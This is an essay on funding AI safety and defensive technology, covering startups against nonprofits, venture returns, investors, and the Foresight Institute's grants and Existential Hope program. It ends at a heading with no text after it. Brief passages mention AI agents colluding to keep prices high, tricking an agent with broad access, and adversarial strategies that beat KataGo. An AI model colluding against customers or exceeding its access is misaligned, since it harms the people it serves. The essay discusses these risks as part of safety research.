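A charity that gives air monitors to 100 schools has to ask its donors again to reach the next 100. A company that sells monitors at a profit can pay for the next batch out of its sales, and investors may pay for the next thousand in advance. A charity can also charge for what it makes, but it can't legally sell shares, as *Don't default to nonprofit* points out.

Investors have far more money than donors. *AI safety needs startups*, by Mawby and Landes, cites an estimate of about $190 billion in venture capital for AI in 2025. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI company, raised $180 million in one round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year. But Flapping Airplanes does general AI research, so its funding doesn't show that investors would put as much into safety. Mawby and Landes also have a professional interest in startups,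 since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, which trains founders.

A company with many possible investors depends less on any one of them. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months, but the grants stopped when FTX collapsed in 2022, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*. A startup that lost a backer this way could look for another, as long as its business was still good. It can also offer shares to engineers whom a charity could not afford, and change its plans without a grantmaker's permission.

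Mawby and Landes put most weight on customers as a test of usefulness. A research group can work on the wrong problem for years if it keeps persuading grantmakers, and nobody may notice that its findings go unused. But a company with a useless product soon runs out of money, and other founders can learn from its failure.

Sales are a good test of a product's value only if the buyer gets most of the benefit. Achaogen, an American company, won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. Doctors try to hold new antibiotics in reserve so that bacteria don't become resistant to them, so a drug can be very valuable to the public and still sell badly.

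### What one success has to earn

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the price of the shares, which matches the first half of Clifford's standard offer at Entrepreneurs First. An investor puts $125,000 into each of 20 companies, $2.5 million in all, and gets 8% of each. Nineteen companies fail. The last one grows, but it sells new shares to later investors along the way, so the original 8% shrinks to 4%. The investor wants back three times the total outlay, or $7.5 million, which means the company has to sell for

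$7.5 million / 0.04 = $187.5 million.

If buyers pay six times a company's yearly revenue, it needs revenue of about $31 million a year.

Tripling an investment over ten years is a return of about 12% a year, and the investor still has to pay for staff, offices and the founders' stipends.

Now suppose the surviving company cleans indoor air. It prevents illness worth $1 billion a year, mostly among people who have never heard of it, and its customers pay it 2% of that. Its revenue is $20 million, so it sells for $120 million and the investor gets $4.8 million. To reach the target, the company would have to capture

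(3 × $2.5 million) / (0.04 × 6 × $1 billion) = 3.125%

of the benefit it creates. The table compares it with two other invented companies. One publishes its air-cleaning design, so that rivals copy it and twice as many people benefit. The other sells security software to banks.

| Company | Benefit per year | Share captured | Revenue | Sale price | Investor's 4% | Return on $2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
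| Clean air, closed design | $1 billion | 2% | $20 million | $120 million | $4.8 million | 1.9 times |
| Clean air, open design | $2 billion | 0.75% | $15 million | $90 million | $3.6 million | 1.4 times |
| Bank security | $100 million | 40% | $40 million | $240 million | $9.6 million | 3.8 times |

The open design does the public 20 times as much good as the bank software but earns the investor less than half as much. An investor who has promised returns to other people will sensibly choose the bank software.

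The result depends on the assumptions. If two of the 20 companies succeeded equally well, each would need only about $15.6 million in revenue, and the clean-air company that closed would pass. Buyers tend to pay a higher multiple of revenue for fast-growing software than for equipment that someone has to install and maintain, so a clean-air company would tend to need more revenue to sell for the same price.

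### Secrets, customers and exits

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that reducing central points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". Companies often make money by controlling something, such as a patent, a secret design or a service that customers can't easily leave. An open design gives up most of that control. Some companies, including several Balvi grantees, still build a business on open source. They can sell equipment or expert help for a free design, or give away one product and charge for others, as PopVax plans to.

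However, Buterin thinks the leading projects in most d/acc fields are proprietary. He worries that this loses public trust and encourages companies to focus on beating each other instead of getting defenses ready in time.

Startups can also have good reasons for secrecy. One startup that builds AI agents for safety research told Catalyze Impact, a London program for new AI safety organizations, that it would keep some of its tools private because of "dual-use risks and to preserve our moat". A moat is whatever stops rivals from copying a business. Both reasons lead to the same decision, so an outsider can't tell how much of the secrecy is for safety.

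Mawby and Landes reply that secret research may still be better than none, and that companies sometimes give knowledge away. Volvo opened its patent on the three-point seatbelt, which they say saved an estimated million lives. But Volvo made its money from cars, and a startup whose only product was the seatbelt would have found giving the patent away much harder.

Investors may also push a company to sell to attackers. Suppose Alice's company finds flaws in phone software and reports them to the manufacturers. An intelligence agency then offers her five times what the manufacturers pay if she tells no one else about the flaws. A charity might be tempted too, but Alice also has shareholders who expect growth and may be able to replace her.

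Venture investors also need an exit, a sale or stock market listing that turns their shares into cash. Most venture funds have to return money to their own backers after about ten years, so a small company that does useful work indefinitely isn't enough for them. A commenter on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* expects AI companies to be the natural buyers of alignment startups, and notes that this "rather pushes against just publishing everything". A buyer could keep the technology for itself or close the project, but it could also spread the technology more widely. Cisco, which bought the AI security startup Robust Intelligence in 2024, is large enough to put a product in front of far more customers than a startup can.

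Woods argues in *Should you start a for-profit AI safety org* that extra money doesn't help a company that is going in the wrong direction, and that in AI safety it is easy to do harm while thinking you are helping. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, fears that founders can rationalize each small compromise as they make it. The usual example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. By 2024 it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*.

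Nonprofits also drift, toward work that impresses grantmakers or gets papers into conferences. Drifting toward customers is probably better if the customers are the people in danger. HelmGuard's move into compliance is a mild case of drift, since its customers do want fewer break-ins. A clean-air company that followed its customers might drift further from public protection, for example by selling quieter fans to luxury offices.

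### Investors in AI security and other defenses

Much of the newer money goes to AI assurance, which means checking that an AI system is safe and secure and does what its maker claims. Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, invests only in this field. Its second fund's first investments were in Apollo Research; Alien Labs, which verifies the identity of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI for sensitive data. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, committed $2.5 million to that fund. DNV sells assurance itself, so it may gain useful knowledge and partners even if the fund's returns are modest.

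Seldon Labs runs an accelerator, a short program that combines investment with coaching. It offers up to $500,000 per startup, according to Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Request For Startups, AI Security*, and planned to take five to ten teams in early 2026. Companies from its first group, including Workshop Labs, have raised more than $10 million and won contracts with Anthropic and xAI. When a potential donor asked what would have happened without Seldon, co-founder Esben Kran replied that it was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies and had blocked a "predatory" investor. If both minimums are close to the actual totals, Seldon accounts for about 6% of the money its companies raised, though good advice might matter more than that.

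Fifty Years, another San Francisco investor, charges no fees and takes no shares for its 13-week program, 5050, but it gets to know promising founders early and can invest in them later. It reports that 340 scientists and engineers have taken part, that they have started 78 companies, and that 95% succeeded in raising a seed round. These figures cover the whole program, whose graduates also make autonomous sailboats and recyclable clothing, so they don't measure how well its newer AI track has done. In the UK, where the government research agency ARIA is a partner in the program, 26 companies from two groups have raised over £7.75 million, according to ARIA's *Backing great scientists to build world-changing companies with Fifty Years*. That averages about £300,000 per company, enough to pay a few people for a year or two.

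*Build an Aligned AI Future* is the AI track's list of companies that Fifty Years would like to fund. These startups would oversee teams of AI agents, make the inner workings of models easier to study, protect data centers, give outside researchers safe access to models, and test how chatbots treat people in distress. Most would have AI companies as major customers, which makes their products easier to sell. But a startup that depends on a handful of AI companies may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about one of them.

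Catalyze Impact let founders choose their legal form. At least seven of the eleven organizations in its winter 2024–25 program were nonprofits or expected to become nonprofits, and only three were companies. One of the nonprofits protects whistleblowers at AI companies, a service that seems unlikely to find buyers. Before the program, Catalyze Impact's *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* set a target for at least 30% of the organizations to raise over $1 million each within a year. Most then asked for $700,000 or less, so the target may not have suited the kind of group that applied.

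Halcyon Futures comes closest to covering the whole of d/acc. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes Halcyon's interests as AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and lists far-UVC, air filtration and screening DNA orders among possible projects. Its founder, Mike McCormick, told The Delphi Podcast that he left venture capital and built the nonprofit first and the investment fund second. Halcyon can therefore give grants to projects that have no customers and buy shares in those that do.

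Granted AI counts at least 13 companies in Halcyon's fund. On Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* page, McCormick says Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organizations and companies in two years and helped them raise over $300 million afterward. The page also lists a $4.2 million investment round in January 2026, which is probably Asymmetric Security's.

Adding these totals would count some companies twice. Workshop Labs appears in both Seldon's results and Juniper's. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he says that Lucid Computing, which proves where an AI system is physically running, went through Seldon and also has money from his fund.

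All these investors report money raised, companies started or contracts signed rather than attacks prevented. The funds are also too young to show whether they can earn the return in the worked example.

### Cybersecurity and pandemic defense

Ralston puts the cybersecurity industry at $300 billion and expects AI safety to grow the same way. Companies began to spend heavily on security once break-ins became expensive. If criminals lock a hospital's records, the hospital loses money that day, so it has a strong reason to pay for protection even if nobody else does.

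Some of the benefit of computer security still goes to people other than the buyer. A thief who takes over Bob's computer may use it to attack Alice, and Bob has little reason to pay for her safety. Many companies also rely on the same free software libraries, and each hopes someone else will check them for flaws. But buyers keep enough of the benefit to support a very large industry.

AI assurance is harder to sell. In 2024 the Social Market Foundation's report *Assuring growth* forecast that the world market for AI assurance technology could reach $276 billion by 2030, but buyers were still scarce in 2026. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that several factors limited both supply and demand. Wahl (2026), in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, writes that demand for outside checks remains well below where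 it needs to be. Wahl was writing for Armilla, which insures AI systems and would benefit from growth in assurance, so this admission is fairly convincing.

Basic research is even harder to sell. In *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences calls advances in that science "a global public good" and funds academics and nonprofits to pursue them. Ralston also concedes that profit is unlikely to solve the most dangerous problems, such as permanent rule through surveillance or misaligned systems that threaten human survival.

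In pandemic defense, the customer is often a government rather than the people at risk. Households can buy masks, but a government usually buys most of the vaccines in an emergency, and it has little reason to buy many beforehand. If keeping a vaccine factory ready costs a company $10 million a year, and a pandemic comes on average once every 20 years, the company has to make at least $200 million in profit when the pandemic arrives, which is when voters will be angriest about high prices. A government can also wait until the company has paid for its research and then offer barely more than the cost of production. Investors can foresee this and may never fund the company.

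Nielsen wanted the makers of the Covid vaccines to earn larger profits, which would have given investors a reason to prepare for the next pandemic. Those profits would also have raised the cost of vaccinating people during the Covid pandemic, unless governments had paid the difference.

Governments can also change their minds, as PopVax found when its American trial did not go ahead. Losing a government customer can be harder for a vaccine company than losing a bank is for a cybersecurity company, because the vaccine company may not find a replacement in time.

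### Paying more for protection

To make safety more profitable, Nielsen suggested a tax on the harms done by AI, modeled on carbon pricing. Buterin later proposed something similar for security: if an AI system hacked into equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner would be liable. Hospitals, laboratories and data centers would then have to consider the harm their machines could do to strangers, and would have more reason to buy good defenses, without the law having to favor any particular product.

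Companies do respond to the threat of legal liability. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced new safety features only after bereaved families sued. Liability would do less to make shops clean their air, because a person with the flu can rarely prove which shop they caught it in.

In an advance purchase commitment, by contrast, a government or donor promises to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, on condition that regulators allowed its use. Taxpayers would have owed nothing under that contract if the vaccine had failed. The clean-air company in the worked example needs another $11.25 million in yearly revenue to reach its target. A buyer could close the gap with a long contract for that amount, which is about 1% of the benefit the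 company creates.

A buyer who makes an advance purchase commitment has to describe the product accurately before it exists. If the contract pays for each filter, the company may install filters in empty rooms. Paying for each infection prevented would be better, but infections are hard to count, as the hotel flu trial in Maryland showed. Commitments may work better late in development than early. When five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines in 2007, manufacturers had already done much of the research, so the money mainly encouraged them to supply poorer countries. A founder with only a promising idea would still need a grant or an investor to survive until the first sale.

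Philanthropic equity can help at that stage. A donor buys shares and accepts a lower return for the sake of the mission. If the investor in the example wanted only its $2.5 million back, the surviving company would have to sell for $62.5 million, which requires about $10.4 million in revenue. Both clean-air companies would meet that threshold, including the one with the open design.

If the shares do well, the donor can give the profit away. Donors to Seldon Labs invest through Manifund, a charitable funding platform, using the same kind of SAFE contract that startups use. Any returns go into their Manifund accounts for future giving. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from conflict and the misuse of AI, invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, according to EA Forum Wiki's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that investors had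 valued it at $965 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake is worth $96.5 million. It is unclear how much Macroscopic still owns, but it gave away around $30 million in 2025.

In the discussion of Mawby and Landes's essay, someone defending safety startups accepted that Anthropic began as a safety company and is now "clearly accelerating the frontier". A donor who holds Anthropic shares gets richer as AI advances faster, which may be what the donor is worried about. A donor who accepts poor terms can also subsidize the other shareholders. If Alice's charity and Bob's venture fund each put $1 million into the same company, and only Bob's fund has the right to be repaid first in a bad sale, the charity has made Bob's investment safer without protecting anyone else.

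Larger sums may be coming. Project Tailwind, which began in September 2026 and is probably run by Coefficient Giving, offers new AI safety organizations funding in the stages venture investors use, from $200,000 at pre-seed to over $200 million for growth, according to Manifund.

A public benefit charter is the least expensive of these remedies and probably the least effective on its own. Seldon encouraged its startups to become public benefit corporations, whose charters state a social purpose. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, directors of such a company must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This gives a founder some legal protection for refusing Alice's intelligence agency. But only shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, not the people who breathe the clean air, and those shareholders generally need at least 2% of the shares. A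 majority of shareholders can vote to give up the status, and a buyer who owns the whole company can do so alone. The charter also doesn't bring in any revenue.

### Buterin's case for public goods funding

Buterin proposes decentralized funding for public goods to address the cost of openness. He wants it to work about as well for public goods as markets do for private ones. It doesn't have to be perfect, since markets aren't either, but it should let good developers keep their work open without "unacceptable compromises".

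He would avoid central planning by letting many people influence the result through neutral rules. In quadratic funding, for example, a project's ideal total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred people who give $1 each produce (100 × 1)² = $10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces only $100. This gives small donors real influence, but it also favors popular projects.

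Retroactive funding deals with that problem by paying for projects once people can see what they achieved. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, lets a limited group of expert "badge holders" decide who gets paid. Buterin thinks this makes funding less of a popularity contest but favors people who know the badge holders personally.

A retroactive reward could provide a startup with income much as a customer would. An investor might pay for an open air-cleaning design today in the hope that a fund will reward it in five years. But the investor can't know how much the fund will pay, or whether it will still exist, and so will probably offer little. An advance purchase commitment reduces this uncertainty by setting the price beforehand. Retroactive rewards are better suited to open-source software, which a few people can write before anyone pays them, than to a vaccine trial with thousands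 of volunteers.

Founders can also raise money from investors for some of their work and from donors for the rest. TamperSec, which lists Clifford's def/acc program among its supporters, makes a secure box for AI hardware that deletes a secret key if anyone tampers with the box. In 2025 it was looking for up to $1.5 million to develop this product, which data centers could buy. It wanted another $500,000 for a way to share the results of hardware security tests without revealing how to carry out the attacks. Sharing these results would help customers of every manufacturer, including TamperSec's rivals, so a donor has more reason to pay for it than an investor.

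## The Foresight Institute's grants and its Existential Hope program

The Foresight Institute is a small American nonprofit that funds early research, including open security work that companies find hard to sell. It has given grants for AI safety since August 2023, and in 2024 it paid out about $1.5 million in grants of all kinds. It also runs Existential Hope, a program that encourages people to imagine good futures and work toward them. Foresight publishes detailed selection criteria but much less about what its grantees have produced.

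Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, according to its *About* page. Drexler is known for the idea of molecular machines that would build things almost atom by atom. Foresight still supports research on such machines, along with research on aging, brains, space and AI. For most of its history it had very little money. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of the institute's tax filings, shows that revenue rose from about $502,000 in 2020 to $9.4 million in 2024.

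Foresight was interested in defensive technology before Buterin wrote about it. Its AI grants opened three months before his first essay on the subject, and its 2023 fellowship already promoted differential technology development, the idea he borrowed from effective altruists.

### How much Foresight gives away

Foresight has advertised a different yearly total at each stage of the program:

| Announced | What the money covers | Yearly total | Typical grant |
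|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Neurotechnology, security and cryptography, safe interaction among many AI systems | $1 million to $1.2 million | Not stated |
| November 2024 | The same three areas, plus automated research and forecasting | $1.5 million to $2 million | Not stated |
| 2025 | The same four areas | $4.5 million to $5.5 million | $10,000 to over $300,000 |
| 2026 | Seven areas, including longevity and nanotechnology | About $3 million | $10,000 to $100,000 |

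The 2025 figure is the least certain. In a call for proposals that year, the Foresight Institute said it would "continue to fund" about $5 million in grants annually. But it had paid only $1.47 million in 2024, and in its previous announcement it had promised at most $2 million. According to Foresight Institute's *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), it ended 2024 with $1.42 million set aside for AI safety. To give away $5 million in 2025, it would have needed about $3.6 million more from new donations or its general reserves. It may have found the money, but the 2024 accounts don't cover 2025 grants or donations.

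The 2026 total covers a broader program, in which applicants working on longevity or nanotechnology don't have to meet the AI safety criteria, so the amount for AI safety is somewhat less than $3 million. Foresight's support for AI safety has fallen sharply if it really gave $5 million in 2025, but has probably grown if it gave about as much as in 2024.

### One donor, then a large cryptocurrency gift

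The program began with a recurring donation of about $1 million a year from a donor whom Foresight didn't name, but this soon proved too little. In an appeal on Manifund, the Foresight Institute reported that its first ten grants totaled $440,000. It thought the same projects could have made good use of $2.4 million, and that another 12 applications it hadn't funded also deserved support.

These figures come from a request for money, so Foresight had a reason to present its applicants as promising. It also acknowledged that the projects might turn out worse than expected, or that the three areas might not matter much for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little. For each extra $1 million, it planned to pass on $800,000 and spend $200,000 on running the program.

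In 2024 Foresight received $4.49 million in cryptocurrency for AI safety and an endowment. Almost all of it seems to have been a single gift, which made up more than half of that year's donations. The accounts don't include the donor's name. They list $2.03 million in an endowment for whole brain emulation, the attempt to copy a brain in software. If Foresight spends 4% of that endowment each year, it will have about $81,000 a year, enough for perhaps one researcher.

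Foresight's general rule is to convert most donated cryptocurrency into dollars as soon as it reasonably can, which protects its budget from price falls like the one that reduced the value of Buterin's ether pledge. The board can approve exceptions. At the end of 2024 Foresight still held cryptocurrency that had cost $3.0 million, about a third of its total assets, so it remained exposed to a fall in bitcoin's price.

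As of June 2026, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* listed its funders as Protocol Labs, which develops decentralized data storage, the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital, and private donors. Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital sits on Foresight's board, as does Dean Tribble of the software company Agoric. Foresight lists Mark Miller, also of Agoric, among its past grantees. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and Miller is a respected security researcher. Foresight has a conflict-of-interest policy, asks applicants about their connections to the institute, and reported no grants to related persons in 2024. It could further reassure outsiders by stating which directors took part in each decision.

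### Software copied from a brain

Foresight's most unusual bet is that brain research could produce safe AI. Most companies train a model on large amounts of data and then try to make it behave well, whereas whole brain emulation would copy a person's brain. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to identify its cells and connections, work out how each of them responds to signals, and run the result on a computer. In 2023 Foresight suggested that such software might be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". If it arrived early enough, people might have trustworthy advanced intelligence before an untrustworthy kind took over.

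The idea has some appeal because people have long experience of judging one another's character, and a copied person would presumably keep the original's attachments and moral sense. But people also lie and seize power. A copy that ran 1,000 times as fast as the original could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and its owner could make thousands of copies. Few people have ever had that sort of power over others, so a good record in ordinary life would be limited evidence of how the copy would behave. In November 2024, the Foresight Institute made the more cautious claim that emulations might be easier to interpret and align than other human-level AI.

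In 2017 Konrad Kording, who is on Foresight's list of grantees, and Eric Jonas studied a simulation of an early video game chip. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the chip's wiring from microscope images, and the simulation could play Donkey Kong. This is encouraging for brain emulation, since it shows that people can copy a device from its wiring without first understanding it. But when Kording and Jonas applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip, they couldn't work out how it processed information, even with perfect data, and an emulated brain might be just as hard to interpret.

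Brains are also much harder to copy than chips. A transistor behaves in a simple, known way, while a neuron's response depends on its type, chemistry and recent activity. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons, but it did not show how strong each connection was.

Because of this difficulty, Foresight also funds "lo-fi" emulation. Researchers might train a model on years of video of Alice, perhaps with some recordings of her brain activity, until it predicts what she would do. This could be much cheaper than scanning every cell. The model might predict quite well what Alice would say at dinner. It would have much less relevant data for running a power grid, which she has never done, and its owner would most need it to reflect her values in a task like that.

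Another risk is that studying how brains learn will help companies build ordinary AI faster. Foresight responds by funding research on this question too. From the start, it invited projects that would examine brain emulation in terms of differential technology development or explain why the field as a whole might not help. This is a sensible use of a small grant, because a convincing case against the field could save later donors millions of dollars.

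### Security, cooperation and automated research

Foresight has worked with computer security researchers for years, and in 2023 it thought AI safety funders were neglecting these researchers' ideas. One is the principle of least authority, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. If Bob asks an AI agent to book a flight, the agent needs his travel dates and permission to spend up to, say, $500, but not his bank password. If it has only that access and somebody tricks it, Bob can lose no more than $500.

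Another approach is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says. One of the best-known examples is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, a leader of that work, is a past Foresight grantee. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of bugs that attackers rely on, though the specification itself may still contain mistakes.

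The Foresight Institute launched the Norm Hardy Prize alongside its grants because even strong security helps little if people switch it off when it gets in their way. Agoric and Protocol Labs provide $10,000 a year for the prize, which rewards designs that make the secure way of doing something the easy way. For example, a phone that lets users pick one photo to share protects the rest of their album without asking them about permissions.

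AI security is less neglected than it was in 2023, now that several venture investors back it. Foresight can add the most by funding work that has no paying customers, such as a free verification tool that every startup could use.

The third area is how many AI systems interact with one another. For example, if two rival shops let AI agents set their prices, each agent may learn that cutting its price leads the other to do the same, and both may then keep prices high without communicating. This benefits the shops at their customers' expense. Foresight wanted ways to detect such collusion. It also wanted agents that find Pareto improvements, which are deals that benefit at least one side and harm nobody. Research on aligning one system with one user wouldn't solve these problems.

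Foresight added automated research to the list in November 2024 because it thought AI could speed up safety research and forecasting. By 2025 it was asking for open-source agents that could read papers, propose hypotheses and run experiments in any field. These agents fit the decentralized part of d/acc well, since a laboratory in a poor country could use the same tools as a rich company. But they are less suited to defense, because an agent that can design experiments in any field can also help someone make AI more powerful or a pathogen more dangerous. Forecasting tools suit defense better, because advance warning usually helps defenders more than attackers.

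In its guidelines, *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025), the Foresight Institute refused to fund general alignment research because many other funders focus on aligning AI systems. This policy makes sense for a donor with a small budget if the neglected areas are promising. Brain emulation, for example, might be neglected because other funders overlooked it, or because they looked closely and thought it would take too long.

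Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science*, a call for proposals, justifies longevity research differently. It argues that aging may be fairly easy to solve after a successful transition to advanced AI, and that people alive now need help to survive until then. This is a reason to care about longevity, but longevity research doesn't make anyone safer from AI. The grants therefore extend beyond defense, as Buterin's "survive and thrive" axis does.

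### Results within three years

Anyone can apply, including individuals and companies, though a company has to explain why it needs a grant. Foresight's staff first check each proposal for fit and quality, and technical advisers then review the strong ones. For AI safety projects, the criteria published in 2025 and 2026 ask about:

- how much the project could reduce existential risk from AI
- whether it can make progress before human-level AI arrives, with concrete results in one to three years
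- how well it matches Foresight's chosen areas
- whether the team has the experience and resources to do the work
- whether it is a risky project that could have a very large effect

The second and last criteria can conflict. A three-year deadline favors projects that are already close to working, while brain emulation may take decades. An applicant can satisfy both by promising a useful step, such as a better method for recording from neurons. Foresight can then check whether the step succeeded, but not whether it will contribute to the long-term goal. The deadline suits security tools better, because people could use them as soon as they are finished.

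Foresight usually pays the whole grant at once, but it pays larger grants in installments that depend on progress. It covers overhead, such as administration and buildings, only up to 10% of direct research costs. American universities often charge the federal government 50% or more. A university that accepts a Foresight grant therefore has to absorb some of the overhead, which is easier for richer universities.

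The 2026 programs also favor "AI-first" projects, which use AI to do most of the work instead of hiring a large team. This suits grants of $100,000 or less, since $100,000 might pay an engineer in San Francisco for only six months.

Foresight has also tightened its rules on openness. In June 2026 it preferred open-source projects but allowed exceptions. For applications due by October 31, its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* required grantees to release the code, data and other outputs the grant paid for. This requirement resembles Balvi's main condition. It is harder to justify for a tool that finds flaws in other people's software, because attackers could use the tool before defenders fix them.

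### Offices in San Francisco and Berlin

Foresight marked its 40th anniversary by setting up two permanent hubs, in San Francisco and Berlin. Longterm Wiki's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes Grant Program* gives their planned opening date as April 1, 2026. Members get a free desk and can apply for time on computers that Foresight controls, which is useful for work on private data. Researchers can apply for space or computing without a grant, but Foresight awards a grant without either only in exceptional cases.

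The purpose is to keep AI research from depending on a few large companies. Someone who rents computing from a big cloud provider can lose access if the provider raises its prices or changes its rules. One of the three calls in October 2026 was therefore for "local compute", machines that individuals and communities own themselves. Another covered cooperation between people and AI systems, as well as AI insurance. An insurer that pays for the damage an AI system causes can charge careless companies more, which gives them a financial reason to be careful. The third was for biology, neuroscience and nanotechnology.

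Foresight believes the hubs are valuable mainly because colleagues meet there every day. For example, a cryptographer might spot a flaw in a neuroscientist's plan for storing brain data long before either read the other's papers. But preferring people who work in person shrinks the pool of applicants. An engineer in Nairobi with two children may be unable to move to Berlin for a $50,000 grant. Foresight has opened a partner hub in Cape Town with the Cape Institute for Safe AI and hopes others will start independent hubs. These would ease the problem and make the network more decentralized than two offices under one funder.

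### What happened to the 2024 grants

Foresight's tax return for 2024 lists 11 American organizations that received a total of $778,845. Nine of them got research grants. Foresight also paid $596,000 to foreign recipients and $93,500 to individuals in the United States. Siviq's summary of the return doesn't identify these recipients, who received almost half the money.

The largest grant, $145,419, went to Empiriqal, a Delaware nonprofit. FAR AI, a research nonprofit that looks for ways advanced AI systems fail, received $107,110. Foresight lists FAR AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, among its grantees. He and his colleagues were already known for beating KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, with odd strategies that an amateur could learn. Security funders might hope for discoveries like this one, but the researchers first published it in 2022, before Foresight's program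 existed.

The University of Pennsylvania received $100,000. Foresight lists two neuroscientists who work there, Kording and Eva Dyer, but the return doesn't show which of them the grant was for. A Californian company called Midfield Security got $90,000. MATS received $70,000. It trains new AI safety researchers, and its main output is their later work. The smallest research grants, of $50,000 each, went to a company called Neurotrust and to the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies. Both grants were probably part of the neurotechnology program.

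The return describes all nine only as research grants. Foresight's 2026 lists give grantees' names and institutions, but not the size of the grants or their results. Neither source links a grant to a paper, a tool or a company, so they don't show what share of grantees produced any of these. Most of these organizations publish research, but much of it would have appeared anyway. If a laboratory with a $2 million budget receives $100,000 from Foresight and publishes 20 papers, Foresight could reasonably claim credit for about one of them. It could claim more if its money paid for a project that nobody else would fund.

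Foresight probably influences less established researchers the most. The 2026 lists include well-known scientists who can raise money elsewhere, such as Dawn Song, a computer security expert at the University of California, and Ed Boyden, who develops tools for studying the brain. The lists also include people with no institution, for whom $44,000 might determine whether they can work on an idea for a year.

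Foresight already has much of the information needed to answer the question, because its 2025 rules required grantees to report twice a year on how they had spent the money and whether they had met their milestones. It could publish one sentence from each final report, including those from failed projects.

### Conferences, workshops and prizes

Foresight organized events long before it had much money for grants. Its main conferences, the Vision Weekends, bring together scientists, founders and donors to discuss where technology is going. In 2024, events brought in $580,641 from participants and sponsors and cost $610,730, excluding staff time.

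The technical workshops are smaller and have a clearer purpose. In 2023 each brought together about 50 people. Senior researchers described problems in their field, participants split into groups to plan projects, and the Foresight Institute gave the best proposals a small grant to continue. This format is more useful than a day of talks because people leave with collaborators and sometimes with money. A good record of the workshops would include how many groups were still working together a year later.

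The institute's best-known award is the Feynman Prize for nanotechnology, which dates from 1993. The chemist Fraser Stoddart won it nine years before he shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for work on molecular machines. Foresight cites this as a sign that it spots talent early, which seems fair. But the prize was worth about $5,000, and Stoddart had been building molecular machines since the early 1990s, so it is very unlikely to have led to his Nobel-winning work.

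### Existential Hope

The Existential Hope program starts from the view that people who think about the long-term future spend too much time on what could go wrong. The philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord introduced the phrase in 2015 as a counterpart to existential risk. They used it to mean the chance of an event that makes the future much better than anyone had expected. Foresight uses it more loosely, for attractive futures that people might work toward together.

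The Existential Hope program has an online platform, a podcast and a small fellowship. Foresight held its first Existential Hope Day in February 2023, and the podcast's audience grew by 30% that year. Guests explain what a good future looks like to them and how their work contributes to it. Recent guests listed on Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* page include the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, but other episodes are about rebuilding democracy in Poland or choosing politicians by lottery. The fellowship supports about seven people a year, mostly early-career scientists and founders, in their own projects.

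Foresight Institute's *Advancing Our Mission in 2024* announced a two-day hackathon in San Francisco that February, where participants would design institutions that could handle scenarios of advanced AI. A working organization based on one of those designs would be much better evidence for the program than attendance figures.

Foresight also teaches worldbuilding, which novelists use to make an invented place coherent. In Foresight's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future*, Allison Duettmann, the institute's chief executive, and Beatrice Erkers, the director of Existential Hope, introduce a free online course they made with the Future of Life Institute. Students imagine how AI could change technology, government, the economy and daily life for the better. Guest lecturers include AI policy expert Helen Toner and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute.

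The exercise is useful because it calls for details that a slogan about clean air would leave out. A student might describe a city in 2045 where nobody catches the flu at school because every classroom has far-UVC lamps. The student then has to decide who paid for the lamps, who replaces them, and what parents did when they first heard that their children would sit under ultraviolet light. An engineer or an official might learn from the answers what to work on next.

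Foresight also ran a worldbuilding competition. The winning entry, *Cities of Orare*, is also set in 2045. In it, people across Africa and the rest of the world adopt a system that spreads political decision-making more widely and improves health and incomes. The choice fits one of the program's aims, to include people outside the few rich countries where most AI development takes place.

The Future of Life Institute is paying for the program to grow. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2026) records a grant of $485,000 for "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide technology and for wider global participation. That would have paid for 11 of Foresight's early AI safety grants of average size. Some of the $485,000 probably came from the Shiba coins Buterin donated.

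### Do hopeful visions change what people build?

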